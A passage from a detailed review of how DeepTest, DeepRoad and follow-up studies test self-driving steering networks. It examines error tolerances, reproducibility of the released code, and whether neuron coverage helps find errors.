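The thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with the Driving Score. Another measure from the 2018 study checks only whether a network correctly chooses left, straight or right. Its correlation was 0.65 with the share of trips completed but fell to 0.22 with the Driving Score. Aich and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests were too simple. The switch from trips completed to the Driving Score probably matters too, since the Driving Score penalizes things like running a red light, which a steering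 error can't measure. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence against a test of lane keeping than against a test of driving in general.

They got a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain. The idea is that errors in unfamiliar situations are more likely to cause trouble. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times on the same input with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and calculated how much the outputs varied. DeepTest could use the same method to rank its violations, although fog might make a network uncertain on nearly every frame.

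The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The new measure combines several errors with weights that Aich and colleagues optimized, and if they used the same 82 models to choose the weights and calculate the correlation, the 0.69 is too high. The models also aren't independent, because many are the same network at different stages of training or with different shares of its neurons switched off. In tests with small physical vehicles, a version of the measure did best on short, staged scenarios with traffic lights and moving obstacles. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary average error of the steering and throttle predictions correlated more strongly with the Driving Score.

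## What later studies repeated, changed and found

Two groups borrowed a tolerance and applied it to new networks, and others tested whether neuron coverage is a good guide for making test images. None of these later studies building on DeepTest and DeepRoad reran DeepTest's threshold experiment on the original models and images, though somebody else may have. Rerunning it could settle several open questions, including whether Chauffeur's tolerance at λ = 5 is 3.4 or 13.7 degrees on the paper's scale.

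### What a rerun would need

ARiSE-Lab's public code covers only part of the experiment.

| Columns of the λ table | What the 2025 copy of the code includes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | Scripts that make the images and record predictions | The code for the tolerance and the filter |
| Rain and fog | No script for making them | The images, or the exact Photoshop settings |
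| Guided search | Scripts that run the search | The original images, and the code for the tolerance |

The missing tolerance code is the smallest problem, because Equations 2 and 3 take only a few lines to program. With the filter limit set to 0.03, a tester could try the mean squared error and then its root, and see which version gives 330 simple violations at λ = 5 and 23,391 at λ = 1. If one version matched both counts, Tian and colleagues very likely used that one.

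The rain and fog tests, which account for 5,189 of the 6,339 violations at λ = 5, are harder to repeat. Someone would have to make new weather images and decide how to show them to Chauffeur. Chauffeur predicts from the previous 100 frames, so showing it one foggy frame after 99 clear ones is a very different test from showing it 100 foggy frames.

A rerun also needs the HMB_3 recording, which ARiSE-Lab links to as a torrent, and the trained weights of all three models. The Epoch weights should be from the copy that Tian and colleagues trained, since another copy would have a different baseline error and therefore a different tolerance. The scripts are written in Python 2 for Ubuntu 16.04 and 2017 versions of the machine learning libraries.

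DeepRoad is harder to reproduce. In *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare their tool with DeepTest and DeepRoad, but found neither source code nor trained models for generating the rain. They had to train a new generator with DeepRoad's design. Some of the steering networks are easier to get. Haq and colleagues used public, pre-trained copies of Autumn and Chauffeur for *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* But a retrained generator would produce different snow and rain, so its counts wouldn't be a direct check on DeepRoad's results, such as the 11,635 violations for Autumn in snow.

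### What the released code does to the images

Even without a rerun, the code helps explain why enlarging the images produced 10 violations for Epoch but none for Chauffeur at λ = 5 and a filter limit of 0.03.

Chauffeur's guided-search script enlarges the whole picture, then shrinks it to 320 by 240 pixels before passing it to the network. The shrinking undoes the enlargement, so the network receives almost the same image as before. If the script for the simple transformations works the same way, Chauffeur's zero does not measure how well it steers.

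Epoch's script cuts 200 rows of pixels off the top of the picture before resizing it. This removes the top 42% of an original 480-row frame but only 7% of a frame enlarged six times, so most of the sky stays in Epoch's view and the road is squeezed into the lower part. This changes Epoch's input, but the effect doesn't much resemble enlargement.

The guided search for Chauffeur also appears to have a bug. The script picks two transformations, as the paper describes, but applies each one separately to the parent image, so the second replaces the first instead of adding to it. Images can still accumulate changes, because a successful image can become the parent of another, but they do so half as fast as the paper's description implies.

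The guided search also uses different settings from the simple transformations. It scales images by 0.5 to 1.9 instead of 1.5 to 6, and multiplies the contrast by 0.1 to 1.9 instead of 1.2 to 3.0. If this version of the script produced the published results, many of the guided images were probably less distorted than a reader would expect. The script sets no fixed random seed, so a second run would produce different images and counts.

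### DeepTest's rule in a verification tool

Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *SDLV*, reused DeepTest's tolerance for a different purpose. Their tool extends DLV, a program that searches for small changes to an image that make a classifier give it a different label. Steering has no labels such as "cat" or "frog", so Wu and colleagues needed a way to decide when two steering angles count as the same. They use two "slack relationships":

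$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta_t| \le \mu \, RMSE \quad \text{and} \quad |\hat{\theta} - \theta_t| \le 0.04\,\xi$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the human label, $\theta_t$ is the prediction on the altered image, and the RMSE is the network's error on the original images. The left-hand condition is DeepTest's Equation 2 after taking square roots, with μ² in place of λ. The right-hand condition is a fixed limit of ξ degrees, because Wu and colleagues also divide angles by 25. They call it a filter, but DeepTest's filter differs in that it accepts or rejects a whole group of images at once.

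Wu and colleagues set both μ² and ξ to 5 and describe these as the optimal values from DeepTest's experiments. DeepTest uses λ = 5 without explaining the choice or showing that it is optimal, and its rule has no equivalent of ξ.

Both conditions limit the same distance, so only the smaller limit has any effect. With ξ = 5, the combined tolerance can never exceed 5 degrees, whatever the value of μ. Wu and colleagues don't report the network's RMSE, which would show which limit was smaller, but their results suggest that it was the fixed one. They ran the search on 100 images with different sets of conditions and counted the images for which it found an unsafe change:

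| Conditions for "the same" steering | Unsafe changes found in 100 images |
|---|---|
| Same neuron coverage only | 29 |
| Multiple of the RMSE only | 43 |
| Fixed limit in degrees only | 47 |
| Both limits | 51 |
| Both limits and the same neuron coverage | 52 |

The fixed limit alone finds slightly more than the RMSE limit, as expected if it were tighter. Using both limits should then give the same 47 as the fixed limit alone, but it gives 51. The extra four must come from chance in the search or from the three experts who checked each result. With that much noise, the increase from 51 to 52 is no evidence that neuron coverage helps, although Wu and colleagues take it as a sign that it does.

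They also tried looser and tighter limits. With μ² and ξ both at 4, the tool found unsafe changes for 63 of 100 images, and with both at 6 it found them for 42. Raising only ξ, from 4 to 5, reduced the count from 63 to 57. Both drops are much smaller than the one in DeepTest's simple column, where raising λ from 4 to 6 removed 81% of the violations. A search can compensate for a wider tolerance by altering the image further, but DeepTest's simple images are fixed before the rule is applied.

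Wu and colleagues require neuron coverage to stay the same, so their tool treats a steering decision as different whenever the number of active neurons changes, even if the angle is identical. They justify this by a correlation of −0.25 between coverage and steering angle, which is far too weak for one to substitute for the other. In one of their examples of an unsafe change, the prediction moves only from 2.57 to 0.23 degrees.

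Unlike Tian and colleagues, Wu and colleagues try to tie the tolerance to safety. They argue that a change of more than 6 degrees is very likely to cause an accident, but they give no evidence for this figure and don't mention speed. Holding the front wheels 6 degrees off for a second moves a car with a 2.8-meter wheelbase about 1.9 meters sideways at 36 km/h. At 108 km/h, a 1-degree error held for the same time moves it farther than that.

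SDLV's developers also compared it with DeepTest's guided search at λ = 5. DeepTest found unsafe images for 19 of 100 seed images, while SDLV found them for 37, 52 or 73, depending on how many values in the network's first layer it could change. The network was a version of NVIDIA's design trained on different footage, so these results don't replicate DeepTest's counts. The comparison is also uneven because SDLV searches directly for violations and takes 5 to 25 minutes to find each one, while DeepTest's search tries to activate new neurons and finds violations only as a by-product.

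### DeepRoad's bound on another scale

Deng and colleagues scaled DeepRoad's 10-degree bound down to 1.39 degrees. They reasoned that DeepRoad's angles are 7.2 times as large as their own, because DeepRoad's run from −180 to 180 degrees at the steering wheel and theirs run from −25 to 25 degrees at the front wheels.

If Deng and colleagues are right, DeepRoad's four bounds are about 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6 degrees at the front wheels. Autumn's jumps of more than 40 degrees would be much more plausible too, because 40 degrees is a modest turn of a steering wheel. But Zhang and colleagues don't explain their conversion, so it's unclear how Deng and colleagues know the range.

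They also use a different ratio to convert the labels in their own data, assuming that 360 degrees at the steering wheel corresponds to 25 at the front wheels, or 14.4 to 1. At that ratio, DeepRoad's 10 degrees would become 0.69, half the bound they used. This would also match the estimate of about 0.7 degrees that follows if DeepRoad's outputs are radians at the steering wheel.

Deng and colleagues' tool, RMT, lets a tester write a metamorphic relation in plain English, such as "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, then the ego-vehicle should slow down" (the ego-vehicle is the car under test). RMT changes the image to match the relation and compares the network's predictions for the original and changed images. Deng and colleagues trained three networks, Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101, on A2D2, a set of driving images with speeds and steering angles, and used a test set of 942 images.

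Two of their seven rules require the steering angle to stay the same, one when the lane lines are removed and the other when buildings are replaced with trees. With the 1.39-degree bound, VGG16 violated the lane-line rule on 16% of images and the tree rule on 42%. Epoch never violated the lane-line rule and violated the tree rule on 1.5% of images. ResNet101 violated neither.

They also repeated the test with other thresholds. They label these as percentages, but the results at "10%" are identical to those at 1.39 degrees, so the labels probably stand for DeepRoad's bounds of 10 degrees and up. On that assumption, VGG16's results are:

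| Label in the paper | Probable bound at the front wheels | Lane lines removed | Buildings replaced with trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4° | 16.0% | 42.4% |
| 20% | 2.8° | 4.8% | 25.8% |
| 30% | 4.2° | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| 40% | 5.6° | 0.4% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 6.9° | 0.2% | 5.5% |

In Deng and colleagues' threshold sweep, doubling the threshold removes 70% of VGG16's lane-line violations. They say that a larger threshold makes little difference, which is true of Epoch and ResNet101, but those networks had almost no violations to begin with. Although the sweep used different networks, images and scale, it shows the same strong dependence on the threshold as DeepTest's and DeepRoad's counts.

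DeepTest's rule would have been much more lenient with these networks. Their steering predictions differ from the human label by 2.65 to 2.73 degrees on average. A root mean squared error is never smaller than the average error, so DeepTest's tolerance at λ = 5 would be at least √5 × 2.65, or 5.9 degrees, which is more than four times the bound Deng and colleagues used.

Epoch and ResNet101 may be less robust than they appear. When Deng and colleagues added rain to all 942 images by three methods, ResNet101 never had more than 2 violations and Epoch never more than 20, while VGG16 had between 501 and 546. Yet all three networks are about equally accurate on the original images. Epoch and ResNet101 may have learned to predict a similar angle for almost every image, in which case rain couldn't change their predictions much. A metamorphic relation can't detect this. Reporting the average error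 of always steering straight ahead would have helped, because a figure close to 2.7 degrees would be a bad sign for all three networks.

The rain experiment is also relevant to Zhang and colleagues' complaint that DeepTest's rain is unrealistic. For VGG16, the violation rate was 53% with simple drawn rain, 57% with the retrained DeepRoad generator and 58% with a newer generator. The choice of network affected the violation rate far more than the realism of the rain did. Deng and colleagues conclude that their newer generator reveals more errors, but for VGG16 it revealed violations on 5 more images than DeepRoad's design, out of 942.

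### When the prediction should change

Most of RMT's rules concern speed and require the prediction to change, which reverses the role of the threshold. If a rule only requires the car to slow down for a pedestrian, any reduction passes, however small. Requiring a larger reduction makes the test stricter, so the number of violations rises with the threshold.

ResNet101 violated the basic rule on 13% of images, but on 89% when the rule required it to slow down by at least 10%. For VGG16, the rate rose from 9% to 89%. (One of the paper's tables gives 86.47% for VGG16 on the basic rule, but 46 violations in 532 images is 8.65%. The table's figure was presumably calculated from 460 violations.) The networks usually predicted a slightly lower speed when a pedestrian appeared, but the drop was rarely large enough to look like a response to danger.

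Epoch violated the basic rule on 55% of images. A network that ignored the pedestrian and randomly raised or lowered its predicted speed would do about as well. A network that always gives the same answer fails rules of this kind, so they avoid one of the difficulties with DeepTest and DeepRoad. The tester still has to choose how much slowing down is enough.

### What drivers thought of the violations

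Deng and colleagues also asked people to judge the predictions, recruiting 64 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The judges saw pairs of original and altered images with VGG16's predictions, and rated how reasonable the new prediction was from 1 to 7. This method was better than DeepTest's manual check because the judges had no part in building the tool and saw a mixture of violations and passes without knowing which was which.

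If the rules detect real errors, violations should get low ratings, but they mostly didn't. For every rule except the ones about trees and night driving, the median rating for violations was 6, so drivers generally found those predictions reasonable. For night driving, the average rating for violations was 5. Replacing buildings with trees gave the result most favorable to the steering bound, with violations averaging 4 (the middle of the scale) and passes 4.8.

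Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people consistently saw the violations as potential errors. They also write that passes had a lower average rating than violations, which would count against the rules. They may have swapped the two groups in that sentence, but the medians of 6 don't support their conclusion either.

The study had too few violations to support a firm conclusion. Deng and colleagues drew images at random instead of taking equal numbers of violations and passes, so violations made up only about 5% of the sample for the pedestrian rules and 7% for the lane-line rule. They acknowledge this and plan to balance the groups in future work. The judges also agreed only moderately. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the ratings of the predictions averaged 0.37, below the minimum of 0.67 that researchers often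 want.

### Tests of neuron coverage

Several other studies examine DeepTest's use of neuron coverage. They are relevant mainly to the guided search, which accounts for 820 of the 6,339 violations. They don't test λ or the filter limit.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, asked whether test images that activate more neurons are better at revealing errors. They made 2,095 sets of 100 images each for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles and follow the design of DAVE-2. They altered the images with adversarial attacks, which calculate a small pixel change that will push the network towards a wrong answer, instead of with fog or rotation. To get sets with different neuron coverage, they added to the attacks a term that rewards activating more neurons and varied its weight.

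For the steering networks, they replaced the tolerance with bins, dividing the range from −25 to 25 degrees into 25 classes of 2 degrees each. This makes the effective tolerance uneven. The classes meet at odd numbers of degrees, so a prediction that moves from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees changes class, but one that moves nine times as far, from 1.1 to 2.9, doesn't. On average, the bins are far stricter than DeepTest's 13.7-degree tolerance for Chauffeur, and fairly close to the narrower estimate of 3.4 degrees.

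Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the success of the attacks, using different networks, attacks and thresholds for counting a neuron as active. Only two were strongly positive, both for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 33 were negative. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. At an activation threshold of 0.2, which Wu and colleagues also chose to match DeepTest, they were between −0.17 and −0.10.

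They also checked how natural the images looked, using two standard automatic measures. Higher coverage went with more natural images in only one of 64 correlations, and with less natural ones in 44. This fits the earlier concern that DeepTest's guided search drifts towards strange images.

However, the way they raised coverage may have weakened the attacks. An attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to cause an error. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average with no weight on coverage, but only 35% with the largest weight. DeepTest's search doesn't face this trade-off, because it makes random changes and keeps those that raise coverage. So these results are good evidence against using coverage to measure how thorough a test is, but weaker evidence that DeepTest's search would have found more violations without using coverage.

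Doubts about coverage also appear in research outside driving. *Fuzzing the brain* tests networks that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system. It notes, citing four other studies, that neuron activations often reveal little about a network's outputs.

Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) used images closer to DeepTest's. They applied realistic transformations to the input of a trained driving network and studied how these affected its neuron coverage and output.

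Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) used combinatorial testing to combine transformations more systematically. In this method, the tester chooses a fairly small set of combinations that still includes, for example, every possible pair of settings at least once. A follow-up, *Evaluation of T Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), compared images made this way with DeepTest's on two pre-trained Udacity models. It scored both methods by neuron coverage, which DeepTest's search is designed to increase, so a higher score wouldn't show that a method finds more steering errors.

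A more direct test would run DeepTest's search twice from the same seed images, once as written and once keeping new images at random, and compare the violation rates for equal numbers of images. ARiSE-Lab's scripts already contain most of the code needed.
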